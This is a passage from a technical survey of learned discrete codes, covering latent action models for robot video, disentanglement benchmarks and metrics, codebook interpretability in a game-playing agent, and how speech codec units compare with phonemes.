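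In the simulation by Zhang and colleagues, labeling the action in 1% of the examples was enough for the code to record the action despite a strong background. Their proof is more limited because it assumes that the label loss dominates and that the action and the background change the picture in separate directions. They also cite experiments by Nikulin and colleagues (2025), who found that action labels helped when the videos contained distracting changes.

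Lee and colleagues compared three of the remedies by training LAPA's latent action model from scratch on the real robot recordings, five times for each method. They then predicted the movement of the robot's hand from the code and repeated the frame-swap test. In the table, a movement error of 0 is perfect, and 1 is no better than always guessing the average. The last column is positive if the predicted frame looks more like the swapped frame than the true one.

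| Training method | Movement error | Frame-swap result |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction alone | 0.419 | +0.69 dB |
| Paired versions | 0.359 | −3.18 dB |
| DINOv2 features | 0.315 | −3.36 dB |
| Action labels | 0.120 | −3.95 dB |

All three remedies made the predictions look more like the true frame. But the paired versions reduced the movement error only from 0.419 to 0.359, so keeping the background out of the code doesn't guarantee that the code captures the action. Action labels reduced the error most, though this comparison favours them because the model was trained on the same kind of data that it had to predict in the test. No method predicted the hand's rotation or grip better than guessing the average.

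In a separate test with a simulated running cheetah, Lee and colleagues used continuous codes and varied the colours and the camera position. An agent trained on codes from reconstruction alone had a normalised score of 0.05. The remedies raised this to between 0.15 and 0.18, a clear but modest improvement. The best remedy trained the code to predict optical flow, an estimate of how each part of the picture moves. Optical flow requires no record of the actions, but it would also pick up background motion, such as a moving curtain.

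*CLAW* tries to prevent copying with a penalty instead of labels or a codebook. During training, a second branch of the model predicts the next frame from the code alone, and the encoder is penalized when the prediction is accurate. The rationale is that an action should be of little use for predicting the next frame without the current one. The penalty discourages the encoder from copying the next frame, but it doesn't clearly separate the action from the background, because a code for "the curtain moved left" would also be of little use without the current frame.

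The study also introduces a leakage score, which is 1 for a code that copies the next frame and 0 for one that has consistent effects in different scenes. In the survival game Crafter, LAPO scored 0.42 and CLAW 0.28. AdaWorld scored only 0.01, but replacing its codes with random ones hardly changed its predictions. A low leakage score can therefore mean that the model mostly ignores its codes.

### Action information in current models

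*LARY* (Nie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how much information about actions current models contain, using a benchmark built from more than a million short videos of people and robots. The researchers trained probes to identify 151 kinds of action from each model's representations, and other small networks to predict the path of a robot's arm.

| Model | Actions identified | Error in arm movement |
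|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2, general video model | 76.6% | 0.25 |
| DINOv3, general image model | 68.7% | 0.19 |
| LAPA with DINOv2 features | 49.4% | 0.63 |
| LAPA with MAGVIT2, predicting pixels | 40.8% | 0.65 |
| LAPA, original | 20.2% | 0.97 |

The general models did far better than LAPA even though they weren't trained to find actions, but they may not separate the action from the background. Their representations are much richer than LAPA's short code, and a probe can pick out the action while ignoring everything else. A model can therefore score well on the benchmark even if its representation also includes background details such as a curtain.

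The two modified versions of LAPA use pretrained vision models and train on more varied videos than the original. The one that predicts pixels identifies twice as many actions as the original, and switching from pixels to DINOv2 features adds a smaller gain. Predicting pixels therefore seems to explain only part of the original's low score.

Nie and colleagues tested the continuous vectors before the codebook lookup, so the scores may overstate how much information the discrete codes carry. In their experiments, reconstruction loss also did not reliably predict which codes were useful for control. The version with the lowest loss had the highest error in arm movement when they varied the number of symbols per code, but the lowest error when they varied the size of the codebook.

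A probe can also succeed because the situation makes the action obvious. If a robot's gripper is already closed around a battery, the next movement may be easy to guess without any code. Zhou, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction Gain*, designed the Latent Action Support Ratio (LASR) to account for this. They train three predictors of the action and test them on new recordings:

- The first receives only the robot's current state, such as the positions of its joints.
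- The second receives the state and the code.
- The third receives the state and a clue unrelated to the action, such as how much of the recording has passed.

The score is the error of the predictor that uses the code, divided by the smaller of the other two errors. Suppose the error is 0.50 with the state alone, 0.44 with the code and 0.40 with the clue, which here is the time. The code improves on the state alone, but its score is 0.44 / 0.40 = 1.1. A score below 1 would mean that the code helps more than the clue does.

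Zhou and colleagues scored five latent action models on recordings of a two-armed robot and on five simulated tasks. In the simulated tasks, they also took four different actions from identical states and checked how often the action decoded from the code was correct.

| Model | LASR, real robot | LASR, simulation | Correct action out of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLA | 0.750 | 0.688 | 65.6% |
| LaWAM | 0.891 | 0.860 | 48.6% |
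| LAPA | 0.922 | 0.831 | 50.4% |
| UniVLA | 1.009 | 1.010 | 25.4% |
| MVP-LAM | 1.095 | 0.988 | 26.8% |

Guessing would be right 25% of the time, so the codes from UniVLA and MVP-LAM provided almost no usable information about the action in these tests. MVP-LAM scored poorly even though it trains its codes to be consistent across camera views, much like the paired versions in the curtain example. The predictors were linear, however, so the codes could contain the information in a form that linear predictors can't use.

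LAPA is the clearest test of discrete codes here because Zhou and colleagues used its actual codes. LAPA used only 46 of its 4,096 codes in 2,048 transitions from the real robot, and one code covered 69.8% of the transitions. Half of the transitions were selected to include similar states with different actions, so this code must have covered many different movements.

A low LASR score doesn't prove that a code represents the action because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, a code could score 0 by copying the future measurement being predicted. Like LARY, LASR doesn't penalise a code for including extra information about the background. The frame-swap test can detect some of this information, but it doesn't measure how well the code describes the action.

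### Codes that are easy to predict but hard to decode

A code can be easy to predict from the current frame but hard to decode into an action. For example, a code that recorded the steady turning of a ceiling fan would be easy to predict but useless for working out what the robot did.

In *Latent Actions from Factorized Transition Effects under Agent Ambiguity*, Nam, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026) compared LAPO with their own system, OTF-LAM-DINO, which first learns a codebook of small local changes, such as a shifting edge, and then combines them into a continuous code for the whole transition. In simulated running and walking tasks with distracting backgrounds, LAPO's codes were slightly easier to predict from the current frame, but OTF-LAM-DINO's codes could be decoded into the true actions with much lower error. Both systems used codes of the same length and the same number of labels.

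Nam and colleagues argue that video alone can't always determine the true action. If an object shifts to the right in the picture, either the object or the camera may have moved. They therefore aim for codes that summarise the visible changes, and use a few labels to connect these changes to actions.

### When the recorded action is the wrong answer

Action labels can be misleading because a log like Crafter's records commands, not their effects. When a wall blocks a movement or the agent fails to make a tool, as in examples from *CLAW*, a code that correctly describes the change may not match the logged command.

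Suppose a player presses "left" 100 times, and a wall blocks 20 of those moves. The player then does nothing another 100 times. A model that records the visible effects perfectly has one code for the 80 successful moves and another for the 120 times when nothing happens. Translating the first code as "left" and the second as "do nothing" gives the right command in 180 of the 200 cases, or 90%. To do better, the model would have to guess from the surroundings when the player was pressing "left" against a wall. Training with the player's commands as labels would reward such guesses, even though the visible change contains no evidence for them.

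Zhou and colleagues partly address this problem by scoring each code against two targets, the recorded command and the physical change that followed. In their robot recordings, the five models ranked in the same order on both targets. The two targets could differ more in a game like Crafter, where many commands have no effect.

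## Image codes tested against known factors

A computer-drawn image always matches the settings that produced it, so researchers have built large sets of images from known factors, such as shape, colour, size and position, to test whether a model's codes recover those factors.

Shapes3D, a widely used image dataset, shows one object in a coloured room. *Structured Coupling for Flow Matching* (2026) lists its six factors: floor colour, wall colour and object colour (ten values each), size (eight), shape (four) and orientation (fifteen). The dataset has one image for each of the 480,000 combinations.

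Other datasets are harder. Isaac3D has nine factors, including a robot's position and the light's direction. One version of MPI3D uses pictures of a real robotic device.

### Scoring a code against the factors

In most of these experiments, the code for an image is a list of numbers. Each place in the list is called a dimension, and the experimenters check which dimensions carry information about which factors. Two common families of scores, DCI and InfoMEC, measure the same three properties under different names:

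| Question | DCI name | InfoMEC name |
|---|---|---|
| Does each dimension describe only one factor? | Disentanglement (D) | InfoM |
| Does each factor occupy only one dimension? | Completeness (C) | InfoC |
| Can a predictor read the factors from the whole code? | Informativeness (I) | InfoE |

Experimenters calculate D by training a predictor for each factor and recording how heavily it relies on each dimension. *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* (2026), for example, trains decision trees on 10,000 images and tests them on another 5,000. A dimension scores 1 if only one factor's predictor relies on it and 0 if all the predictors rely on it equally. D is the average of these scores, weighted by how heavily the predictors rely on each dimension overall.

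Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues (2023), in *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization*, introduced InfoM, which needs no predictor. It starts from the share of the uncertainty about each factor that each dimension removes. Suppose there are two factors and two dimensions:

| | Floor colour | Object shape | Largest value divided by total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Dimension 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

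The last column averages 0.7. With two factors, this average can't fall below 0.5, so InfoM rescales it to (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4.

A code can contain all the factors and still mix them. When Hsu and colleagues trained a plain autoencoder on Shapes3D, a linear predictor could recover the factors almost perfectly from the whole code (InfoE was 0.98). But InfoM, which measures how far each latent variable encodes only one factor, was only 0.41.

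The scores also differ in what they count as a fault. *From Core to Detail* (2026) describes a model that spread each colour factor of Shapes3D evenly over two dimensions. An older score, the mutual information gap, compares the two dimensions that carry the most information about a factor. It therefore counts this sharing as entanglement, and it ranked the model below three VAEs. D ranked one version of the same model first. Having two dimensions that both mean "wall colour" is only a mild fault, as is having two codes that both mean "left".

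InfoM has its own limitation because it compares one dimension with one factor at a time. It can't give a meaningful score to the XOR bit from the four-object example, which carries no information about shape alone or colour alone when the two are independent and each takes its two values equally often.

### Why independent factors can be impossible to recover

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method can recover independent continuous factors from arbitrary data without further assumptions. Their proof builds a second set of factors that explains the images equally well. With two factors, size and brightness, it works as follows:

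1. Convert each factor to a percentile.
2. Convert each percentile to a score on the standard bell curve, so that the 84th percentile becomes about 1.
3. Plot the two scores against each other and rotate the plot by 45 degrees.
4. Convert the rotated scores back to percentiles, and then to the original units.

When two independent factors follow the same bell curve, their values form a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation. The new factors are therefore independent and have exactly the same distribution as the old ones. But each new factor depends on both size and brightness. An object at the 84th percentile for both has scores of (1, 1), which the rotation turns into (1.41, 0), or the 92nd and 50th percentiles.

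A decoder that reverses these steps before drawing the picture produces the same images with the same frequencies, so nothing in the data favors size and brightness over the rotated pair. Almost any other angle would also work, so there are infinitely many alternatives.

The theorem doesn't imply that every model fails on every dataset. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that real data may have structure the theorem ignores, and that training may naturally favour the true factors.

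Locatello and colleagues also tested how often this happened with the methods of the time. They trained 12,600 models, using six kinds of VAE with continuous codes, six strengths of each kind's main penalty, 50 random seeds and seven datasets. One kind, the β-VAE, increases the VAE's usual penalty for codes that depart from the prior. Another, the β-TCVAE, penalises statistical dependence between dimensions.

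They then tested whether good models could be identified without labels, using the reconstruction error, the ELBO and two other scores available from training. Some of these scores correlated with factor recovery on some datasets, but there was no consistent pattern. The choice of method explained 37% of the variation in recovery scores on average, method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest.

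Settings that worked well on one dataset helped little on another. Locatello and colleagues used labels to choose the best setting, then compared it, on a new seed, with a randomly chosen model. The chosen setting matched or beat the random model 80.7% of the time on the same dataset, but only 59.3% on a different one. These figures are for continuous VAEs from 2018. Methods have since improved, but researchers still usually need labels to tell which of their models are good.

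### What a limited set of values rules out

The rotation in the proof requires factors that vary continuously. Suppose instead that size and brightness each take the values −1, 0 and 1, which gives nine combinations. Rotating by 45 degrees replaces them with their sum and difference, apart from scale, and each of these takes five values, from −2 to 2. A code with two dimensions of three values each can't represent each rotated factor in its own dimension.

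As the four-object example showed, discreteness doesn't exclude every wrong code. The wrong codes tend to need a more complicated encoder and decoder, because in them neighbouring codes stand for unrelated images. A preference for simple networks could therefore favour the right codes, but the reconstruction loss alone does not.

### Recovering the cell but not the exact value

Continuous factors can also have natural boundaries, and Barin-Pacela, Ahuja and colleagues (2023) proved in *On the Identifiability of Quantized Factors* that a learner can use these to recover a coarse version of each factor. They assume that the factors' joint density, which describes how common each combination of values is, jumps at certain values of each factor. A jump is "independent" if it occurs at the same value whatever values the other factors take.

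For example, suppose that objects range in size and brightness from 0 to 1, and the density changes sharply at 0.5 on both scales. Within each of the four cells, the density is constant:

| | Dim (below 0.5) | Bright (above 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Small (below 0.5) | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Large (above 0.5) | 1.6 | 0.8 |

Size and brightness aren't independent here, since large objects tend to be dim and small ones bright. But the density jumps at every point on the boundary between small and large, from 0.4 to 1.6 for dim objects and from 1.2 to 0.8 for bright ones. It also jumps at every point on the boundary between dim and bright.

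Now suppose the images depend on size and brightness through an unknown function that is smooth and reversible. The function can bend the two lines, but it can't erase them or create new ones. A learner can look for another smooth, reversible function that straightens the lines and aligns them with the axes of the code. Barin-Pacela and colleagues prove that each cell of the resulting grid must match one cell of the original. The learner might swap the two axes or reverse their direction, which only renames the cells.

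The exact values within each cell remain unknown. Because the density is uniform within a cell, the learner's function could rotate the points inside it, by an amount that shrinks to zero at the edges, without changing the density. A small, dim object would still be assigned to the right cell, but its recovered size could depend on its brightness.

The proof requires an unbroken range of possible factor values, at least one jump for each factor and a further technical condition on the grid. The jumps must also have no gaps. If small and large objects were equally common among the bright objects in the example, the line between small and large would disappear there, and the guarantee would no longer apply. In return, the function from factors to images can be much more flexible than in the mixture-prior results, which require it to be piecewise linear.

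The theorem is about dividing continuous factors into cells. It doesn't cover factors that are discrete to begin with, and it doesn't show that an ordinary VQ-VAE will place its boundaries where the density jumps.

*Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement* turns the idea into a training penalty called Cliff, which encourages steep changes in the density along each dimension that stay in the same place when the other dimensions vary. On pictures of two balls whose coordinates had jumps designed to fit the theory, recovery was still well short of perfect. Cliff's codes had an average correlation of 0.71 with the true coordinates, compared with 0.61 for the next-best method.

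On Shapes3D, Cliff reached a D of 0.80, compared with about 0.70 for a β-VAE. However, the researchers used D to choose the training settings. Locatello and colleagues had warned against this, because someone with unlabelled data couldn't choose settings this way.

### Latent quantisation

Hsu and colleagues' quantised-latent autoencoder, QLAE, gives each latent dimension its own codebook of ten numbers. The encoder outputs a list of real numbers, and the model rounds each one to the nearest entry in that dimension's codebook before passing the list to the decoder. Training uses the straight-through estimator, with codebook and commitment losses like those of a VQ-VAE.

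This arrangement makes it easier for the decoder to give each value a consistent meaning. If training changes one number in the codebook for dimension 3, every code that uses that number changes too. In a VQ-VAE, changing one codebook vector affects only the inputs mapped to that vector.

QLAE also uses unusually strong weight decay, a penalty that keeps the network's weights small, to favour simple mappings from the code to the images. Hsu and colleagues conjecture that if the code is organised, the simplest mapping will be the true one, or close to it.

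A shortage of codes can't explain QLAE's success, because it has far more than it needs. For Shapes3D it has twelve dimensions, twice the number of factors, which gives 10¹² possible codes, or about two million for every image.

The table gives InfoM for QLAE, two versions of it with parts removed, and several other models.

| Model | Shapes3D | MPI3D | Falcor3D | Isaac3D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
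| Plain autoencoder | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| β-VAE | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| VQ-VAE | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| QLAE | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| QLAE, one shared codebook | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| QLAE, no weight decay | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.63 |

Hsu and colleagues kept only autoencoders that reconstructed the images almost perfectly, so the differences in InfoM come from how the codes are organised rather than how much of the image they preserve. One model averaged 0.40 and another 0.76, which is direct evidence that a low reconstruction loss doesn't guarantee that a model recovers the known factors.

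Discrete codes alone didn't help much. The VQ-VAE's average score was about the same as the β-VAE's, and QLAE without weight decay scored only slightly better. On Shapes3D, most of the improvement came from weight decay, and separate codebooks had no effect. Separate codebooks mattered more on Falcor3D, a set of computer-drawn indoor scenes, but an ordinary VQ-VAE with strong weight decay scored 0.74 there, slightly above QLAE.

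When Hsu and colleagues changed one dimension of QLAE's code at a time on Isaac3D, usually one factor in the picture changed, but sometimes two did. QLAE's InfoC score on Shapes3D was only 0.55. This is partly unavoidable, since one dimension with ten values can't describe fifteen orientations by itself.

Hsu and colleagues say they don't understand why the method works as well as it does. They also acknowledge that they may have fitted it to the benchmarks, whose factors are discrete like its codes. A test with continuous factors would show whether the method finds real structure in the data or mainly benefits from the match between discrete codes and discrete factors.

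### Later methods and inconsistent scores

Baykal, Kandemir and Unal (2024), in *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders*, thought that codebooks of equal size were a poor fit for factors with different numbers of values. For example, ten entries are too few for fifteen orientations but more than enough for four shapes. Their model, FactorQVAE, shares one codebook of numbers across all dimensions and adds a penalty on statistical dependence between them. To estimate this dependence, a second network learns to distinguish real codes from fake ones made by shuffling each dimension separately across images. If it can't tell them apart, the dimensions are independent.

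*Disentanglement with Holographic Reduced Representations* (Velasquez Olivera, Thomas and Saad, 2026) uses a different structure, in which each code consists of several slots. Each slot has a fixed random vector as its label and a value vector from a learned codebook. The model combines each label with its value and adds the results into a single vector. To read a slot, it applies an approximate inverse of the label, which returns the value with some noise. A small network then cleans it up before the codebook lookup.

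Both groups compared their models with QLAE on Shapes3D:

| Source of the scores | QLAE, InfoM | New model, InfoM | QLAE, D | New model, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu and colleagues | 0.95 | – | 0.81 | – |
| Baykal and colleagues | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Velasquez Olivera and colleagues | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.88 |

QLAE's InfoM fell from 0.95 in the original experiments to 0.71 and 0.77 in the later ones, which used different network designs. Both new models beat QLAE's later scores but not its original score. FactorQVAE also scores higher than QLAE on InfoM but lower on D, although both scores are meant to measure whether each dimension describes only one factor. These results make it hard to conclude that one kind of codebook is best.

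The same problem affects the harder datasets. On the real-robot version of MPI3D, Velasquez Olivera and colleagues report a D of 0.55 for their model and 0.51 for QLAE, but Hsu and colleagues had measured 0.36 for QLAE. QLAE's score differs between the two studies by almost four times the new model's lead. The new model's InfoM averaged 0.68 over four datasets, compared with 0.65 for QLAE.

*Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) describes another method, which draws images with a diffusion model that turns random noise into a picture in small steps. The method reached a DCI score of 0.84 on Shapes3D but 0.46 on MPI3D. The best methods of 2025 and 2026 can therefore separate most of the factors in simple computer-drawn rooms, but they still mix many of them in harder images.

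The number of parts in the code also matters. In *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (2026), increasing it from 10 to 30 left informativeness on Shapes3D at 0.999 but lowered completeness from 0.79 to 0.69. The code kept the information about the factors but spread it over more parts.

Reconstruction error also predicted recovery poorly in Baykal and colleagues' results. On all three datasets, the plain autoencoder had the lowest error and also one of the two lowest values of D. On Isaac3D, the model with the highest InfoM, 0.86, had the highest error.

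Baykal and colleagues also tested whether a value keeps its meaning from one image to the next, which none of these scores measures directly. They exchanged one dimension at a time between pairs of Shapes3D images. For one pair, FactorQVAE transferred each factor exactly. For another, a dimension that represented only the floor colour didn't always produce the right colour in the new image. They conclude that a dimension can represent a single factor even though its effect depends on the rest of the image. In other examples, no setting of the floor-colour dimensions produced an orange floor.

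### The codebook of a game-playing agent

Outside these benchmarks, researchers usually add a codebook to make a model work better, without specifically training it to separate factors. IRIS is an agent that learns to play games partly by predicting what will happen next. It turns each picture of the game into symbols from a codebook of 512, and another network learns to predict the symbols for the next picture. If each symbol stood for an object, an operator could read the agent's predictions directly.

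Eaton, Balloch and colleagues (2024), in *The Interpretability of Codebooks in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning is Limited*, tested this in the survival game Crafter. They trained IRIS until it stopped improving, recorded 127,434 steps of play and examined its codes as follows:

1. For each code in a picture, a method called Grad-CAM produced a heatmap of the regions most closely connected with that code. It calculates this from the network's activations and gradients.
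2. They cut out the regions where the heatmap was strongest.
3. A separate network, trained to classify photographs, turned each cut-out into a list of numbers.
4. They measured how similar each code's cut-outs were to the average of all the cut-outs for that code, and compared the result with randomly chosen cut-outs.

If a code stood for "tree", its cut-outs should all show trees and resemble each other. Most codes scored only slightly above the random baseline. The few exceptions included code 46, which consistently picked out the numbers showing how many items the player is carrying, and some codes that matched grass or water. Even among ten of the most consistent codes, only a handful formed clear clusters, and some formed several.

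Eaton and colleagues suggest a plausible reason. IRIS reconstructs the whole picture from a combination of codes, so it does not need to describe each object with a single code. Unlike QLAE, it has no separate codebooks to encourage each part of the code to specialise.

However, the heatmaps are weak evidence for what an individual code means. Eaton and colleagues discarded the 90% that were blank, so the results describe only the remaining tenth. Each vector the encoder produces also depends on the whole picture, so a code could describe something outside the region that the heatmap highlights, and the cut-out would miss it.

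The similarity measure also has problems. It relies on a network trained on photographs, which may miss what matters in small, blocky game pictures. The network might also give different numbers to two cut-outs that share a simple property, such as a dark left edge, even if the code tracks that property perfectly. The measure also favours rare codes, because each cut-out is compared with an average that includes it. A code with one cut-out would score a perfect 1, whatever the cut-out showed. Eaton and colleagues avoided this in their cluster analysis by including only codes with at least 500 cut-outs.

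Eaton and colleagues say that their results disprove the idea that vector quantisation alone makes a model interpretable. The results make it unlikely that most of IRIS's codes stand for single objects, but they don't show that the codes lack any stable meaning. A more direct test would use the game's own record of what is in each square to count how often each code occurs with grass, water, trees and so on, as in a code–primitive table. This test wouldn't rely on heatmaps or a second network's measure of similarity.

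## Speech codes compared with phonemes

Speech researchers routinely count how often each code occurs with each known label, a direct test that IRIS's codes still need. Linguists have labelled many recordings with phonemes, the units of sound that distinguish words in a language, such as the vowels in the English words "bit" and "bet". Researchers can train a model on sound alone and then compare its codes with these labels.

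### Phonemes as human categories

In the grid world, every change came from a list of operations that the experimenters had programmed, but speech is not produced from such a list. A speaker makes sounds by moving the tongue, lips and vocal folds, and the movements for one sound overlap with those for the next. For instance, the lips already round for the vowel during the "s" of "soon".

Linguists sort the resulting sounds by whether swapping one for another can change a word. English speakers release a puff of air after the "t" in "top" but not after the "t" in "stop". The two sounds are variants, called allophones, of one phoneme because no two English words differ only in the puff. In Hindi, the puff does distinguish words, so the two sounds are separate phonemes.

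A code that separates the two kinds of "t" doesn't match the English phoneme, but it records a real difference in sound. Phonemes aren't the only reasonable units. *Discrete Unit based Masking for Improving Disentanglement in Voice Conversion* (2024) lists phonemes, phonemes in context and parts of phonemes as possible units, and all three require human knowledge of phonetics.

Mouth movements are a better candidate than phonemes for the process that generates speech. *Self-supervised speech unit discovery from articulatory and acoustic features using VQ-VAE* (2022) trained codes on recorded movements as well as sound, but still scored them by how well they distinguished phonemes.

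### The 2017 test and its successor

In their original VQ-VAE paper, van den Oord and colleagues trained a model with 128 codes on raw speech. It produced one code every 40 milliseconds. After training, they matched each code to whichever of 41 phonemes it most often accompanied, then used these matches to predict the phoneme at each moment. The predictions were right 49.3% of the time. With random codes, this method would always guess the most common phoneme and be right 7.2% of the time.

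They concluded that the codes were closely related to phonemes. *Discrete representations in neural models of spoken language* (2021) more cautiously found that such codes capture phonemes "to some extent". This caution seems right, since the assignment was wrong about half the time. A method that also used the preceding codes might have done better.

Chorowski, Weiss and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised speech representation learning using WaveNet autoencoders*, made the test stricter by assigning codes to phonemes on one set of labelled recordings and measuring accuracy on another. Accuracy was 58.6% with 256 codes and 64.5% with 32,768. A network of the same design trained directly on phoneme labels reached 80%, so a shortage of codes doesn't explain most of the gap.

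Some of the agreement came from the designers' knowledge of speech. The encoder received features that engineers had developed for speech recognition and that discard most information about pitch. In a shorter training run with 256 codes, accuracy was 52.5% with these features and 37.6% with raw audio.

### The ABX test

The Zero Resource Speech Challenges, a series of competitions in learning the units of speech without any text, use a test that doesn't require each code to have its own phoneme. It checks whether a model's representations keep different sounds apart:

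1. The experimenters take two short clips from one speaker that differ only in the middle sound, such as "beg" (A) and "bag" (B).
2. They take a second "beg" from a different speaker (X).
3. The model encodes all three clips. A program aligns the resulting sequences in time and measures the average distance between their vectors.
4. The model makes an error if X is closer to B than to A.

Guessing gives an ABX error rate of 50%, and a correct phoneme transcription gives 0%. Changing the speaker makes the test harder for codes that mainly describe the voice. But a phoneme can have ten codes without causing any errors if the codes' vectors are close together. A low error rate therefore shows that the codes preserve the differences between phonemes, not that they recover a list of phonemes.

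On data from the 2017 challenge, Chorowski and colleagues' codes had an error of 8.8% in English and 11.0% in French, compared with 23.4% and 25.5% for the organisers' baseline. Their error in Mandarin was 11.4%, well above the challenge winner's 7.4%. The Mandarin recordings totalled only about two and a half hours, and the input features discarded pitch, which Mandarin uses to distinguish words.

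Most entries to the 2020 challenge were discrete autoencoders, according to Dunbar, Karadayi and colleagues (2020), in *The Zero Resource Speech Challenge 2020*. Two of the strongest came from van Niekerk, Nortje and Kamper (2020), in *Vector-quantized neural networks for acoustic unit discovery in the ZeroSpeech 2020 challenge*. One was a VQ-VAE, and the other, VQ-CPC, was trained to pick the true upcoming codes out of a set that also contained 17 false ones, rather than to reconstruct the audio.

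| System | ABX error, English | ABX error, Indonesian | Bits per second, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' baseline | 35.6% | 27.5% | 72 |
| VQ-VAE | 14.0% | 6.2% | 412 |
| VQ-CPC | 13.4% | 5.1% | 421 |
| Recogniser trained on transcriptions | 29.9% | 16.1% | 38 |

Both models had less than half the error of the recogniser trained on transcriptions. This is probably because the recogniser had to assign one phoneme to each sound in a very short clip, while the codes could preserve finer differences. But the VQ-VAE's codes used more than ten times as much information as a phonetic transcription, which needs about 39 bits per second (see the last column). Dunbar and colleagues concluded that the best codes were "an order of magnitude more detailed than the phonemic representation".

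With the same data and the same number of codes, the codes VQ-VAE learned by reconstruction were only slightly worse than those VQ-CPC learned by prediction. But both models were trained in ways that helped them ignore the speaker's voice. VQ-VAE's decoder received the speaker's identity separately, and VQ-CPC's false codes came from the same speaker as the true ones, so it couldn't use the voice to tell them apart. Prediction doesn't automatically produce codes that resemble phonemes. When van Niekerk and colleagues drew the false codes from a mix of speakers, VQ-CPC's error in English rose from 13.4% to 36.2%, worse than the 27.0% for an ordinary spectrogram.

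### Rebuilding audio and predicting masked speech

Most speech codes trained by reconstruction now come from neural codecs, which compress audio and rebuild it. EnCodec, a widely used codec from 2022, describes each moment of audio with several codebooks in sequence. The first gives a rough approximation, and each later one encodes the error that remains.

HuBERT, a speech model from 2021, learns to predict labels for speech instead of reconstructing the audio. *Phone-purity Guided Discrete Tokens for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2025) describes its training as a loop. A clustering program first groups short stretches of speech by simple acoustic features and labels each stretch with its group. A network then receives recordings with some parts masked and learns to predict the labels for those parts. The program clusters the network's internal vectors to make better labels, and training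 repeats. Researchers use the final clusters as codes, called HuBERT units.

To compare such codes with phonemes, researchers often use phone-normalised mutual information (PNMI), which *HuBERT* (2021) defines as

PNMI = 1 − H(phoneme | code) / H(phoneme)

where H(phoneme) is the uncertainty about the phoneme before seeing the code and H(phoneme | code) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If the code reduces the uncertainty from 4 bits to 1, the score is 0.75.

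In *SpeechTokenizer*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) calculated PNMI on the training recordings of TIMIT, a set of English sentences with phoneme labels. They compared EnCodec and HuBERT with their own codec, SpeechTokenizer, which learns to rebuild audio and to match its first codebook to HuBERT's internal vectors. In *PAST*, Har-Tuv, Tal and Adi (2025) used TIMIT's test recordings and added a codec that learns from phoneme labels and written transcriptions. The ABX errors below are from *PAST* and are for clips from different speakers.

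| Codes | Training | PNMI, TIMIT training set | PNMI, TIMIT test set | ABX error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnCodec design | Rebuild audio | 0.28 | 0.32 | 26.7% |
| HuBERT, 500 units | Predict masked labels | 0.43 | 0.67 | 4.7% |
| SpeechTokenizer | Rebuild audio and match HuBERT | 0.71 | 0.72 | 4.5% |
| PAST | Rebuild audio and predict phonemes and text | – | 0.75 | 3.5% |

HuBERT's score differs so much between the two columns that small differences between studies mean little. In both columns, though, the codes trained only to reconstruct audio match phonemes least closely.

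Ye, Sun and colleagues (2024) made a better controlled comparison in *Codec Does Matter*. They trained two codecs on the same data for the same number of steps. One codec reconstructed only the audio. The other also took HuBERT's features as input and reconstructed both. Adding the features reduced the ABX error of the first codebook from 31.2% to 4.9%. The second codec still learned by reconstruction, so the improvement came from changing what it had to reconstruct, much as DINOv2 features improved the action codes.

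Har-Tuv and colleagues' experiments also show that better agreement with phonemes can make reconstruction worse. Adding phoneme labels and transcriptions to one network's training raised its PNMI from 0.35 to 0.75, but the signal-to-noise ratio of the rebuilt audio fell from 7.0 to 4.8 decibels, or about 65% more error relative to the signal. Training on reconstruction alone would not favor this trade-off.

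A good PNMI score doesn't guarantee a good ABX score, or vice versa. Phoneme labels alone gave a PNMI of 0.71 but an ABX error of 22.3%, while transcriptions alone gave a PNMI of only 0.50 but an ABX error of 5.5%. Part of the reason may be that PNMI uses only the first codebook, while the ABX test uses the combined output of all eight.

Despite EnCodec's low scores, its codes contain the words, in a form that its decoder can use but a small speech recogniser has trouble using. When Zhang and colleagues rebuilt speech from all eight codebooks, a strong recogniser got 5.1% of the words wrong, compared with 4.6% for the original recordings. A small recogniser that they trained directly on the codes got 30.9% wrong, and 61.5% with the first codebook alone. On HuBERT units, it got 9.9% wrong.

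### Codecs in 2025 and 2026

Much of this information can lie in combinations of codes, as in BigCodec, a codec with one large codebook. In *Bringing Interpretability to Neural Audio Codecs*, Sadok, Hauret and Bavu (2025) counted how often each BigCodec code occurred with each of 100 HuBERT units. On average, a code's most common unit accounted for only 8% of its uses. But a network that read whole sequences of BigCodec codes predicted the right unit 73.6% of the time.

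Mimi, a codec whose first codebook learns partly by matching WavLM, another masked-prediction model, has the highest recent score. *Probing the phon\*, representations of the Mimi codebooks* (Saloev, Ballier and Pacquetet, 2026) reports a PNMI of 0.84, compared with 0.22 to 0.29 when the codes were shuffled. On average, a code's most common phoneme accounted for about 89% of its uses, but a phoneme's most common code accounted for only about 39% of its occurrences. Each phoneme's occurrences were spread over the equivalent of about six equally common codes.

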